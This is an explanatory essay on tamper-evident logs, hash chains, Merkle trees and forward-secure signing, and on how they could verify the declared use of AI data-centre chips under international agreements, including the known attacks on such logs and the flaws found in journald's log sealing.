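# Tamper-evident logs and signed usage records for AI chips

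## What a seal shows and what a tamper-evident log shows

A tamper-evident log is a list of records designed so that a later check can detect whether anyone has altered it. Computer scientists developed such logs for audit records, which an intruder or a dishonest employee has good reason to edit. Researchers in AI governance now want to apply them to AI chips, the data-centre processors, such as NVIDIA's H100, that companies use to train and run large AI models. Each chip, or a device attached to it, would periodically record the chip's activity and sign the entry. A regulator, a treaty body or an auditor could then compare the entries with what the chips' owner had declared.

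Chips attract this attention because the other ingredients of AI are harder to control. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a chip is a physical object, while data and algorithms are not. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks, confirming that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. Throughout, the *operator* is the party that owns or holds the chips and may want to hide how it uses them, and the *verifier* is the party that checks the operator's records. Logs help with the first task and part of the second, since a verifier can demand an account of every chip in a known data centre, but they don't help with data centres that nobody has found.

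### The numbered seal

People sealed jars, tombs and railway cars long before they needed to protect data this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, still relies on small metal seals. The IAEA's *Safeguarding the Future* explains that a seal lets an inspector close a container, come back three years later and know whether anyone opened it. The inspector verifies what is inside, then records the seal's number and unique marking and attaches the seal. On the return visit, the inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal to headquarters in Vienna, where staff check that it is the same one. The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021 and has since introduced a design that inspectors can check on the spot.

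An intact seal shows that nobody has touched the material since the last inspection. A broken seal, or one with the wrong number, shows that somebody has, but an ordinary metal seal doesn't show who did it, when, or what they took. Only someone who inspects the seal and knows what the original looked like can learn this. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) explains that seals neither delay an intruder, as locks do, nor summon help, as burglar alarms do. Johnston objects to the word "tamper-resistant", since many seals break easily and are useful because they are hard to repair.

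Seals detect tampering less reliably than most of their users suppose. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia count a seal as defeated when someone reaches the contents without leaving evidence that the seal's inspection procedure can find. By that standard, they used cheap tools to defeat all 94 seals they studied. Johnston's later study covered 244 designs, 46 of them in use for nuclear safeguards, and his team defeated every one, in a median time of 43 seconds. About 60 per cent of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures, many of them changes to how people install and inspect the seal.

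According to Johnston, seals usually register an intrusion but fail to preserve the evidence until the inspector arrives, because the intruder can erase it or replace the seal with a counterfeit. A chip's accurate record of a forbidden training run is vulnerable in the same way if it sits for a month on the operator's own disks.

### Setting a log beside it

A log shares two limits with a seal. It cannot stop anyone from running a forbidden workload or deleting the file, and it is useless if nobody checks it. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* includes the second limit in its definition: a log is not tamper-evident if the party keeping it knows that nobody will audit a given entry, because that party can then tamper with the entry undetected. Johnston designed some of his prototype seals to prove that the inspector had examined them, because inspectors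 who falsely claimed to have done so were a problem for many programmes.

In other respects, a log is better than a seal. It can record times, quantities and descriptions, while a seal shows only whether someone has tampered with it. The verifier can also copy the log, check it remotely and give it to a colleague for a second opinion. But because logs can be copied, an operator can prepare two different versions and show them to different people, whereas everyone who inspects a container sees the same seal.

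The most serious difference is that an IAEA inspector looks into the container before sealing it, whereas nobody from the verifier's side watches an AI chip write a record. The seal therefore preserves something the inspector already knows, but a log can preserve a false record intact. Crosby and Wallach concede that a malicious source could insert garbage, and promise only that nobody can secretly hide or alter an event once it has correctly entered the log. Seals have a similar weakness, since Johnston describes insiders who leave a door ajar before sealing it, but that takes a conspiracy, while a chip's operator is already in a position to enter false records.

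### The terms

In cryptography, a *hash* is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data of any size, computed so that finding two different pieces of data with the same fingerprint is infeasible. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains that hashes are useful between parties who distrust each other because somebody who hands over the hash of a file today cannot pass off a different file as the promised one tomorrow. Hash functions can become insecure over time, which matters for records that must remain trustworthy for years. SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995, but in 2017 researchers produced two different inputs with the same SHA-1 hash.

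A *digital signature* is a number computed from a message with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check it, but only the holder of the private key can make it. A log's keeper who has signed its latest state cannot later disown that state without claiming that someone else took over the system. A *message authentication code* (MAC) does a similar job with a single secret key, used both to make the code and to check it. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, describe MAC-based logs as suited to a small private group of verifiers. A MAC is a poor fit between treaty partners because either side could have produced it and an outsider could not tell which one did.

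*Firmware* is the low-level code that runs a device's components. Many chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. *Attestation* is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the firmware or software it is running. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that attestation does not reveal how anyone uses the chip's resources. A chip running firmware signed by its manufacturer may be serving a chatbot or training a prohibited model.

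For hardware, *tamper resistance* means making interference difficult, for instance with a steel case. *Tamper response* means the device senses an attack and acts, for instance by erasing its keys. *Tamper evidence*, as the encyclopedia entry *Tamper Evidence* defines it, aims to leave an irreversible physical change that can be observed in a later audit. The entry adds that engineers treat "tamper-proof" as an aspiration.

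Petrie and Aarne (2025) argue in *Part II* of a study of hardware-based guarantees for AI chips that evidence of tampering is enough for verifying past use, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. Backing a promise about future use requires a response to tampering that permanently disables the chip, because an operator who no longer cares about getting caught will break the seal. Logs help verify past use, but they still depend on the hardware underneath. Anderson observes in *Security Engineering* that an attacker can replace the software on a computer that does not resist physical tampering, and that includes the software that writes the log. Baker and colleagues therefore want random inspections of any chip whose protections are only tamper-evident.

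### A cluster of 100,000 chips

The rest of the discussion uses this example. An operator has declared a cluster of 100,000 AI chips. Every ten minutes, each chip writes one record of what it did in that period. The operator controls the building, the host computers (the ordinary servers that feed work to the chips) and the power supply.

That makes 144 records per chip per day, 14.4 million for the cluster, and about 167 every second. If each record takes 300 bytes, the log grows by a little over four gigabytes a day. This volume is manageable, since Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second, including signatures, on a single processor core.

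The main difficulty is that the operator controls the machines. Much of the older work on secure logging assumes that a machine is honest until an intruder takes it over, and tries to protect the entries written before then. Ma and Tsudik say that nothing can protect later entries without outside help from a remote server or trusted hardware. If the operator has held the machines since delivery, there are no earlier entries to protect. Commercial logging services can also depend on trusting the operator. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) gives the example of AWS CloudTrail, Amazon's log of activity in its cloud, whose integrity checks depend on trusting Amazon. That assumption fails when the operator is a party to the dispute. Today's chips don't remove the need for this trust. According to Monfared and colleagues, the H100 has no built-in sealed logging, and anyone with privileged control of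 the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters.

### Five ways a record can mislead

| Problem | What the operator does | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| False entry | Has a chip record "idle" while it trains a model | Evidence about the physical world |
| Missing entry | Runs a chip with its logging switched off | Evidence about the physical world |
| Later alteration | Rewrites March's records in June | Cryptography alone |
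| Truncation | Deletes the newest six hours of records | An outside party that knows how far the log had got |
| Split view | Gives the regulator one log and a treaty partner another | Readers who compare what they received |

Cryptography alone can expose an altered record, but not always one altered by the operator. If each record contains the hash of the one before it, changing a record from March breaks the link to the next record, and a verifier can find the break by recomputing the hashes. An operator with full control can also recompute them and hide the change. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-assisted genome design, reports that its own log has this limit. The chain detects accidents and unprivileged tampering, but not a rewrite by whoever administers both the log and its verification. Detecting a change by the operator requires either records signed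 with a key the operator cannot use or a hash the verifier kept from before the change.

Even with that key, the operator can truncate the log undetected. If the operator deletes the last 36 records of every chip, the remaining records still link up and their signatures are still good, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. *BioFirewall* therefore lets the verifier supply a latest hash and a record count stored elsewhere. Ma and Tsudik mention that writing entries at a fixed rate would also help, but dismiss it for most systems because events come at irregular times. The chips in the example do write at a fixed rate, so an inspector who arrives at noon will ask why the log stops at six in the morning. The operator, who controls the power, can answer that it failed. An outside party that received the log's latest hash and count at 11:50 can refute this, because it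 knows that later records existed. But it can't show that records existed if the operator suppressed them before sending the hash.

In a split view, the operator shows two readers different logs. Both logs can be internally consistent and correctly signed, so neither reader can detect the split alone. If the readers compare what they were shown, the signatures prove that the operator signed two incompatible histories. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* gives a reason to expect that this will eventually happen. A reader who insists that each new version extend the last one forces the operator to maintain the false branch indefinitely, and one mistake about who should see which version exposes it. Crosby and Wallach suggest either that readers share the signed statements with each other or that the operator publish them where everyone sees the same one.

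False and missing entries are hard to detect because they create no inconsistency in the log. Hiding even a small share of a cluster can matter. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips running for several months. An operator who hid 5,000 chips in a 100,000-chip cluster for three months would conceal large-scale use while keeping accurate records for the other 95 per cent.

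To catch this, a verifier has to learn something about the machines by another route, such as inspecting them, re-running the declared work or measuring electricity. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests electrical measurement, using 23.4 hours of recordings of the current that a chip drew while idle, training or answering queries. The method compares later readings with a reference recording of the declared work, so it needs an accurate reference but no examples of prohibited work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of declared idle time, which made the error obvious. A corrupt reference is more dangerous because, if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording it, the monitor can later miss hidden training and raise no alarm on the declared work.

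## Linking records so that a later change shows

### A chain of four records

Suppose one chip in the cluster writes four records, each giving the percentage of a ten-minute period during which the chip was busy: 4, 97, 96 and 5. To form a *hash chain*, the logging software computes a link after each record by hashing the previous link together with the new record:

new link = H(previous link ‖ record)

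Here H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". Real hash functions are too laborious to work by hand, so this example uses a toy one that adds the record to the previous link, squares the sum and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from zero and the first record is 4, so the first link is 4 squared, or 016. The next record is 97. Adding it to 16 gives 113, whose square is 12,769, so the second link is 769.

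| Record | Original entry | Original link | Altered entry | Recomputed link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 016 | 4 | 016 |
| 2 | 97 | 769 | 5 | 441 |
| 3 | 96 | 225 | 96 | 369 |
| 4 | 5 | 900 | 5 | 876 |

Now the operator changes record 2 from 97 to 5 to make the chip look idle. If the operator doesn't change the stored links, a verifier who recomputes them gets 441 where the log has 769. Replacing 769 with 441 only moves the mismatch to record 3, whose link now comes out as 369 instead of 225. Correcting that link moves the mismatch to record 4. Once the operator has corrected the last link as well, the altered log is as consistent as the original. Only someone who kept the original last link, 900, can tell that the log should not end in 876.

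That person needs to store only the last link. It depends on every record before it, so it is enough to check all of them, whether there are four or four billion. Three digits are too few in practice, because a forger could search for a different record that also gives 769. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces 256 bits, which makes such a search infeasible.

### Time-stamps and newspapers

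*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed linking hashes in this way to prove when a document existed. Inventors had long relied on laboratory notebooks, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later. But someone can alter a digital file without leaving a mark on the disk. In the proposed scheme, a customer sends the hash of a document to a time-stamping service, which adds the date and signs the result. This keeps the document private, but the signature alone does not prevent the service from back-dating a certificate.

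To prevent false dates, the service puts details of the previous customer's request into each new certificate, with a hash of the earlier linking data. It also tells each customer who came next. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next customer for theirs, check whether it contains the disputed hash, and repeat the check with later customers. The service cannot back-date a document because other people already hold the certificates from the earlier date, and it cannot post-date one because it would need requests that have not yet arrived. Haber and Stornetta concede that the service could still cheat in one way, by preparing a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

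That defence works because the customers don't know each other. In the AI cluster, every record comes from a chip in the operator's building, so there is no independent party to check with, and faking a long chain takes little more work than faking a short one. Someone outside the operator's organisation therefore has to keep a copy of the last link.

The inventors, Haber and his colleagues, printed a hash every week in the Sunday *New York Times*, among the public and commercial notices. They had been doing so for more than two years when Haber described the practice in a message that May (1994) forwarded, in *coming soon*, to the cypherpunks mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts. To alter the record, a forger would have had to change copies in homes and libraries across the country. The example cluster writes about 100 million records in a week, and with weekly printing its operator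 could rewrite any of them until the paper went to press.

Haber and Stornetta also suggested that a company could hash each day's documents into a log and time-stamp only the log. They expected this to help most where nobody has a reason to falsify a document until long after writing it, as with routine papers that later turn out to be incriminating. But an operator who starts a prohibited training run knows from the start which records are incriminating, and can falsify them before hashing them.

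A printed hash also becomes less reliable as evidence as its hash function weakens. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, showed how to renew a time-stamp by using a newer method to time-stamp the document and its old certificate together before the old method fails. The 1991 paper had mistakenly proposed renewing the certificate alone, which lets a forger keep the certificate and swap the document once people can find two documents with the same old hash. A verifier who needs chip records to last for decades must therefore have the records themselves rehashed.

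### The same four records in a tree

With a chain, checking one old record against a published link means working through every record in between. Bayer and colleagues reduced those N steps to about log₂ N by combining the hashes in pairs, like players in a knockout tournament, and publishing only the winner. The structure is called a *Merkle tree* after Ralph Merkle, who had used it earlier for a directory of encryption keys. For four records it looks like this:

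```
           root
          /    \
         e      f
        / \    / \
       a   b  c   d
       |   |  |   |
       1   2  3   4
```

The letters a to d stand for the hashes of the four records. Hashing a and b together gives e, hashing c and d together gives f, and hashing e and f together gives the top hash, or *root*. Changing record 2 changes b, e and the root, but not the other hashes.

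An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular record is in the log. Suppose the verifier already holds the root and asks about record 2. The operator sends the record and two hashes, a and f. The verifier then:

1. hashes record 2 to get b;
2. hashes a and b together to get e;
3. hashes e and f together and compares the result with the root.

If the operator sends an altered record, step 1 gives a different b. To still reach the same root, the operator would have to find two inputs with the same hash. The verifier never sees records 1, 3 and 4, which matters to a company that regards its chip usage as a trade secret. But if a record contains only a whole-number percentage, its hash would reveal that percentage, since the verifier could try all 101 values. Including a random number in each record prevents this.

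A *consistency proof* shows that a longer log extends a shorter one without changing it. Suppose the verifier noted the root when the log had only three records. At that point c had no hash to pair with, so the old root was the hash of e and c. The log now has four records and a new root, and the operator sends c, d and e. The verifier hashes e and c together, which should give the old root. Then the verifier hashes c and d together to get f, and hashes e and f together, which should give the new root.

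The same e goes into both calculations, and each result must match the corresponding root. If the operator altered record 2 in the meantime, neither the original e nor the altered one gives both roots. Some proofs are even shorter. When a log grows from four records to seven, for example, the verifier needs only the hash covering records 5 to 7, because the old root is also the root of the new tree's left half.

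If records and pairs of hashes were hashed the same way, an operator could join the hashes a and b, present the result as a record, and produce a valid proof for it, since its hash is e. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the specification for web certificate logs, prevents this by adding a zero byte before each record and a one byte before each pair of hashes when hashing them. A specification from the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, defines a common format for both kinds of proof that works for any log.

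A tree is as easy to recalculate as a chain, so transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* advises readers to keep copies of old roots. Even then, consistency proofs do not rule out a split view. As Laurie and colleagues warn, an operator who keeps two separate logs can give each reader valid proofs for the one that reader has seen. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a tree-based log for the actions of AI agents, therefore overstates what consistency proofs do when it describes them as a guarantee that a log has not forked.

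### A logger that nobody trusts

Crosby and Wallach built their 2009 design around auditing. Clients create entries, a logger stores them, and auditors check the logger. Unlike older designs, theirs allows for a logger that cheats from the start, even though the logger alone writes and signs the log. Crosby and Wallach trust a client only while it is submitting an entry, because it may later conspire with the logger to remove that entry. The design also requires at least one honest auditor.

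After each entry, the logger returns a *checkpoint*, a signed statement of the log's current size and root. The client immediately passes it to the auditors, who can demand an inclusion proof for any entry and a consistency proof between any two checkpoints. Without these audits, the logger could roll the log back to an earlier state and add different entries from there.

In the cluster, the chips are the clients, the operator's server is the logger and the verifier is the auditor. But the operator also controls the chips' surroundings and the network that carries their checkpoints. If the operator changes an entry before any checkpoint covering it reaches the verifier, all later proofs will be valid.

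To test the design, Crosby and Wallach took four million log entries from their department's servers and replayed them 20 times, making a log of 80 million. Signing the checkpoints took 83 per cent of the processing time, while hashing took little. Moving the signing to other machines would raise the rate from 1,750 entries a second to 10,500. Signing only one checkpoint in 16 would have a similar effect, since a later checkpoint covers all the earlier entries.

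The prototype produced between 10,500 and 18,000 consistency proofs a second. It produced 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent entries still in memory, but only 32 a second for entries picked at random from the whole log, because the machine had to fetch them from a hard disk. Even the slower rate would be enough for spot checks, since proofs for one per cent of the cluster's daily records would take about 75 minutes.

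The design also lets an auditor check that search results are complete. Each hash in the tree carries a summary of the records below it, such as the largest payment in a log of bank transactions. An auditor who asks for every payment above some amount can confirm that the logger left none out, because any branch it skipped must carry a summary no higher than that amount. The check cannot expose false entries, however. For AI chips, the summary could be the highest level of activity. The logger can also use the summaries to delete old entries and prove that it deleted only those it was allowed to. In one test, it kept only a single server's entries, which made up 1.92 per cent of the total, and what remained took up 2.29 per cent of the original tree.

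### What a year of records costs

At 14.4 million records a day, the example cluster writes about 5.26 billion a year, which take up 1.6 terabytes.

In a single tree of 5.26 billion records, the path from a record to the root has at most 33 steps, because 2³³ is the first power of two above that number. An inclusion proof therefore contains up to 33 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about one kilobyte. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash. Packaging makes the proofs larger. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal, 2026) reports an average of 1,006 bytes for proofs of 14 hashes. At the same ratio of proof size to hash data, a proof for the cluster would be under 2.5 kilobytes.

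With a single chain, the operator would have to supply a hash for every record after the one being checked. For a record picked at random from a full year, that averages 2.6 billion hashes, or 84 gigabytes. Crosby and Wallach made the same comparison for their log of 80 million entries and got 800 megabytes for the chain and about three kilobytes for the tree.

Rehashing an entire year is feasible, however. Yağız and colleagues processed more than 130,000 synthetic records a second on one workstation, and at that speed the cluster's year would take about 11 hours. A verifier with a full copy of the log can therefore check all of it, but the operator can forge it just as easily, so the length of a log gives no protection. Yağız and colleagues also report that their system found every altered entry, but this follows mathematically from their assumption that the root is stored where the attacker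 cannot change it.

Storing the tree takes just under two hashes per record, or about 336 gigabytes a year. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* describes a way to save nearly half of that by dividing the tree into blocks, storing only the bottom row of each block and recomputing the rest when needed. Logging software is also fast enough for the cluster, which produces 167 records a second. Google's *Tessera v1.0 is here* reports that the company's current software handles more than 10,000 entries a second on an ordinary file system, about 60 times the cluster's rate. Existing web certificate logs take in roughly 300 entries a second, according to transparency.dev's *Introducing TesseraCT*.

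### Chain, tree or both

A tree is the obvious choice for a log this large if only efficiency matters, but a chain is the simplest way to record order. Bayer and colleagues thought chains best for records such as a laboratory notebook, where the exact sequence of entries matters. They imagined a company chaining its own accounts and sending the final link for each period to a shared service, which would gather many companies' links into a tree. *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging what AI agents do, has a similar structure. It chains every record and periodically builds a tree over a batch, whose root is then time-stamped. Its claim that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator holds only for records that entered the chain.

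Each chip in the cluster could keep its own chain. Every ten minutes, the operator's server would gather the 100,000 newest links into a tree, with a fixed place for each declared chip, and add that tree's root to a second tree covering the whole year. A proof for one record would need up to 17 hashes from the first tree, up to 16 from the second, and the chip's previous link. The total of 34 is one more than a single tree would need.

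The extra hash makes the log easier to query. If a chip fails to report, it leaves a visible gap in the tree for that ten-minute interval. To check one chip's full history for the year, a verifier can rehash its 52,560 records (less than 16 megabytes) in under a second and request a single proof for the last link. In one chain shared by all the chips, those records would be scattered among billions of others.

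Separate chains also mean that chips don't have to wait for each other. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem inside a single computer, where existing logging systems lost between 31 and 98 per cent of their records under heavy load. Its system gives each processor core its own key and its own running authentication code, which, together with better buffering, reduced the losses to almost nothing. A cluster that logs one record per chip every ten minutes won't be overloaded, so the stronger reason for separate chains is that a chip can compute each link itself, before the record passes to a machine the operator controls. But hashing requires no secret, so the operator's server could compute the same links without the chip.

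## Signing records with keys that are erased after use

A chip that holds a secret key can attach to each link an authentication code, or *tag*, that nobody can compute without the key, so the operator's server cannot impersonate the chip. But the chip needs the key every ten minutes, so the key has to stay in the machine, and an intruder who takes over the machine also gets the key. The intruder can then rewrite last month's records and give each one a correct tag.

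Cryptographers took up this problem in the late 1990s. In *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001, first version 1998), Bellare and Yee studied *forward security*, which means that a thief who steals today's key cannot use it to forge records under earlier keys. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey gave the example of an electronic wallet, such as a smart card, that resists tampering imperfectly and only occasionally connects to a bank's computers. They wanted the wallet's log to survive a break-in, so that the bank would notice the break-in at the next inspection.

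They acknowledged that the method protects only entries written before the takeover, and that preventing deletion would take hardware such as a printer or a write-once disk. They also noted that a machine with a constant, reliable connection to a trusted computer doesn't need the method, since it can send each entry there as it writes it.

### One key per record

In its simplest form, the method has four steps:

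1. Before logging starts, the chip and the verifier share a first key, K₁.
2. The chip tags record i with the key Kᵢ.
3. It computes the next key by hashing the current one: Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ).
4. It erases Kᵢ.

Hashes are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so whoever steals a key can compute all later keys but no earlier ones. The verifier, who kept K₁, can compute every key.

A chip in the example cluster reaches record 5,000 after nearly 35 days. Suppose an intruder breaks in at that moment and copies K₅₀₀₀ before the chip erases it.

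| What the intruder tries | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change record 4,200 | Detected | The new tag would need K₄₂₀₀, which no longer exists on the chip |
| Remove record 4,200 and close the gap | Detected | The verifier checks the next record with K₄₂₀₀, but the chip tagged it with K₄₂₀₁ |
| Delete records 4,900 to 4,999 and carry on logging | Detected | The next record would need K₄₉₀₀ |
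| Rewrite record 5,000 | Undetected | The intruder has its key |
| Write false records from 5,001 onwards | Undetected | Hashing K₅₀₀₀ gives every later key |
| Delete everything from record 4,900 and stop | Undetected, unless the verifier knows the log was longer | The remaining records and tags are genuine |

Schneier and Kelsey's full design tags the latest link of a hash chain instead of the record alone, so one valid tag authenticates all the records before it. The design also encrypts each record with a key derived from that record's tagging key, so an intruder can't read the old records either. The trusted computer can let an outside reader decrypt some types of record without letting that reader alter any.

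All of this depends on step 4. Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz (2021), in *SealFS*, call secure deletion arguably the weakest point of their system, because modern disks make it hard to guarantee that deleted data is gone. Their system takes its keys from a long file of random data rather than deriving them from each other. The administrator generates the file, copies it to a USB drive and locks the drive away. The machine uses its own copy piece by piece, overwriting each piece after use. At 32 bytes a key, one chip's keys for a year would take only 1.7 megabytes, but the machine would have to store all the future keys from the start and reliably destroy each one after use.

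### Who can check the tags

As with any MAC, a verifier who holds K₁ can forge records as well as check them. Anyone who steals the verifier's copy can do the same, even if the chip has erased its own keys.

*Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) showed how to use public-key cryptography so that someone can verify a log without being able to create its records. One simple way to do this is for the chip to generate a new key pair for each record. The chip signs the record together with the next public key, then erases the private key it has just used. Anyone who knows the first public key can check the first record, learn the second public key from it, and continue to the end of the log. A thief who takes the private key for record 5,000 can forge that record and later ones, but not earlier ones.

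Signatures take more computation than shared-key tags and are usually larger. This matters on a busy server but hardly at all here. With a common type of signature, each record would need 64 bytes for the signature and 32 for the next public key, which would add about 1.4 gigabytes a day to the four the cluster already logs. A treaty body would have little reason to accept shared keys to save that amount of storage.

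### Aggregate tags

Some schemes combine all the tags into a single *aggregate tag* to expose truncation and save space. Suppose the tags of three records are 412, 087 and 650, and the machine keeps only the last three digits of their running total. The total goes from 412 to 499 to 149. An intruder who breaks in after the third record finds 149. To delete that record undetected, the intruder needs the earlier total, 499, but can't get it by subtracting 650 because the machine has discarded that tag and erased the key needed to recompute it.

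Real schemes use longer tags and usually combine them with a bitwise operation called XOR instead of addition. A verifier who finds a wrong total knows that someone changed the log but not where. A system could narrow down the location by saving the running total from time to time. But if it saves 499 in readable form, the intruder can delete the third record and reset the running total to 499.

Zhao and colleagues found this flaw in KennyLoggings, an earlier system that stores a readable tag with every entry. Their own system, Nitro, occasionally saves an encrypted total. After each entry, it uses its current secret to derive the next secret, the next key and, when needed, a mask for encrypting the total. It then overwrites the old secret. The intruder can copy the encrypted totals but can't recover the masks. The auditor, who knows the first secret, can recompute the masks and find the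 last point up to which the log is intact.

Their security definition, *forward authenticity*, assumes that the attacker chooses the log entries, then receives the current key and secret, the final total and all the encrypted earlier totals. To win, the attacker must change or remove at least one original entry and still produce a total that the auditor accepts. Adding false entries at the end doesn't count, since nobody can prevent that. An attacker can always win against KennyLoggings by cutting the log at any point and presenting the tag stored there. Zhao and colleagues proved that winning against their scheme would require breaking the underlying cryptography or guessing a tag.

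### The race between an event and its tag

A tag protects an entry only once the machine has computed it. Ordinary logging software queues events and processes them a little later to avoid slowing the computer down. An intruder who gains full control quickly enough can edit the queue and remove the traces of the break-in before the machine tags them. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments showing that an intruder can do this in time. The remedy is to tag each event immediately inside the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, and replace the key before the intruder can reach it.

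Immediate tagging slows programs down. KennyLoggings adds 40 per cent to their running time. It also prepares 3.2 megabytes of keys in advance, which gives an intruder more secrets to look for. Nitro holds about 1.2 kilobytes of keys and secrets on a 36-core machine. In stress tests, existing systems used 10 to 25 times as much extra processor time for logging as Nitro did, and 2 to 10 times as much when running everyday software such as a web browser.

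Zhao and colleagues found that QuickLog2, the best earlier tamper-evident system, lost 31 per cent of its entries while the machine compiled the Linux kernel and 98 per cent in a test of reading and writing files. Nitro never lost more than 2.2 per cent. The cryptography alone doesn't explain the difference. When they added Nitro's cryptography to a fast existing logger without redesigning the rest, the logger lost between 10 and 52 per cent, compared with at most 5 per cent before. An intruder could overload the machine on purpose to make it lose entries, and the missing entries would leave no invalid tags because they were never tagged.

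The chips in the example would give an intruder far more time to change records before they are tagged. If a chip adds up its activity and tags the result only at the end of each ten-minute period, someone who takes control in the ninth minute can change the figures for the first eight.

### The faked crash

Machines can also lose records without any tampering. When a computer crashes, entries in temporary memory disappear. The current key may be lost too, if the machine had deleted the old one but not finished storing the new one. A verifier has to tolerate some such losses, or every power cut would look like fraud.

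The *crash attack* exploits that tolerance. An intruder deletes the incriminating entries, destroys the current key and aggregate tag, and crashes the machine. According to *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019), Blass and Noubir showed in 2017 that all existing secure logs were vulnerable. Blass and Noubir's defence, SLiC, encrypts the entries and shuffles their order, so an intruder who sees the file only once can't tell which entries are newest.

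Avizheh and colleagues considered an *adaptive* attacker, an insider who can read the log file after every entry. The attacker can save a copy of the shuffled file on Monday, restore it on Thursday, remove the keys and claim that the machine crashed on Monday. They showed that a verifier who relies on the secret key alone cannot defeat this attack. A real crash on Monday could have left the same file, so any test that accepts files from real crashes will also accept the restored one.

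Their solution adds a second key and a small protected memory, which the attacker can read only after taking over the machine. The first key changes with every entry, as before. The second changes at random entries, on average once every m entries, and the machine tags those entries with it. An honest crash will rarely happen while the second key is changing, so the verifier treats a missing second key as tampering. If the attacker leaves the second key in place but cuts the log back past that key's last change, the key will have changed more times than the remaining log shows.

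The attacker therefore escapes only if the second key did not change during the deleted stretch. If that key changes every m records on average, the chance of this is at most (1 − 1/m)^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of deleted records beyond the few that any crash might destroy. Hiding six hours of one chip's activity means deleting 36 records. This succeeds at most 2.3 per cent of the time if the key changes every 10 records on average, and at most 70 per cent of the time if it changes every 100. However, frequent changes make it likelier that an accidental crash will destroy the key and make an innocent operator look guilty. To reduce that risk, Avizheh and colleagues suggest using several slow keys that change at different rates.

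This design is meant to avoid relying on anyone outside the machine. If an outside party is available, regularly sending it the log's latest hash is a simpler way to deal with both truncation and faked crashes. In *Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023), that party is a trusted notary, and a hash chain covers the entries that a device has not yet sent. Even without an outside party, anyone hiding a three-month training run behind a faked crash would have to claim that thousands of chips had been out of action the whole time.

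### What went wrong in Linux

Ordinary software already uses key erasure. The logger journald is part of *systemd*, which starts and manages services on most Linux computers. Since 2012, journald has offered a feature named Forward Secure Sealing, which seals the log every 15 minutes by default and then destroys the key. *Practical Secure Logging* (Marson and Poettering, 2013) presents the method that generates these keys, which was designed so that an auditor can compute any key without first computing all the earlier ones.

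That method is sound, but Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, found three flaws in the software around it, all present since 2012:

- The checking tool rejected new entries sealed with an old key but accepted old entries sealed with a new key. An intruder could steal today's key, rewrite January's entries and seal them again.
- The logger wrote no seal for a period without entries. An intruder could delete the last entries and resume logging, and the gap looked like a quiet spell.
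- The seals didn't cover the indexes that the software uses to filter the log. An intruder could alter an index so that an administrator who asked for one program's entries would not see them all.

The first flaw defeats the purpose of erasing old keys, because a thief no longer needs them. It went unnoticed for about a decade in software that most Linux distributions install by default, although users have to turn sealing on.

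Dörre and Ottenhues reported the flaws to the systemd maintainers in January 2023. The maintainers acknowledged the report in February and stopped replying in March without accepting that there was a vulnerability. In June the researchers published a preprint, *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*. The US government's National Vulnerability Database still marks the filtering flaw as disputed. According to its entry, *CVE-2023-31437 Detail*, the vendor reportedly denied that any of the findings was a security vulnerability. The maintainers nevertheless accepted fixes for the first two flaws in autumn 2023 and released them that December in version 255. The truncation fix is weaker than the one Dörre and Ottenhues recommended. If the logger was stopped and restarted during the last full period before a break-in, an intruder can still remove what it wrote after the stop.

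The Linux company SUSE rates the severity of the truncation flaw at 2.3 out of 10, while the US database rates it at 5.3. SUSE assumes that the attacker needs high privileges on the machine, which lowers its score, but sealing is supposed to catch intruders who have those privileges.

Anyone designing a log for AI chips can easily avoid the first two mistakes. The verifier's software should check that each record's time matches its key, and chips should write a record even when idle, as those in the example do. Storing the verifier's key takes more care. TII's *Forward Secure Sealing for Audit Logs* documents a system called Ghaf, which uses systemd's sealing and backs up the verification keys to shared storage. Anyone who holds a verification key in systemd's scheme can compute all the sealing keys, so an intruder who reached that storage could forge the entire log.

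### When the owner is the intruder

All these schemes assume, as the older work did, that the machine was honest until somebody broke into it. Kelsey himself later wrote that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written", in a message that Travis H. (2006) passed on to a cryptography mailing list in *Interesting bit of a quote*.

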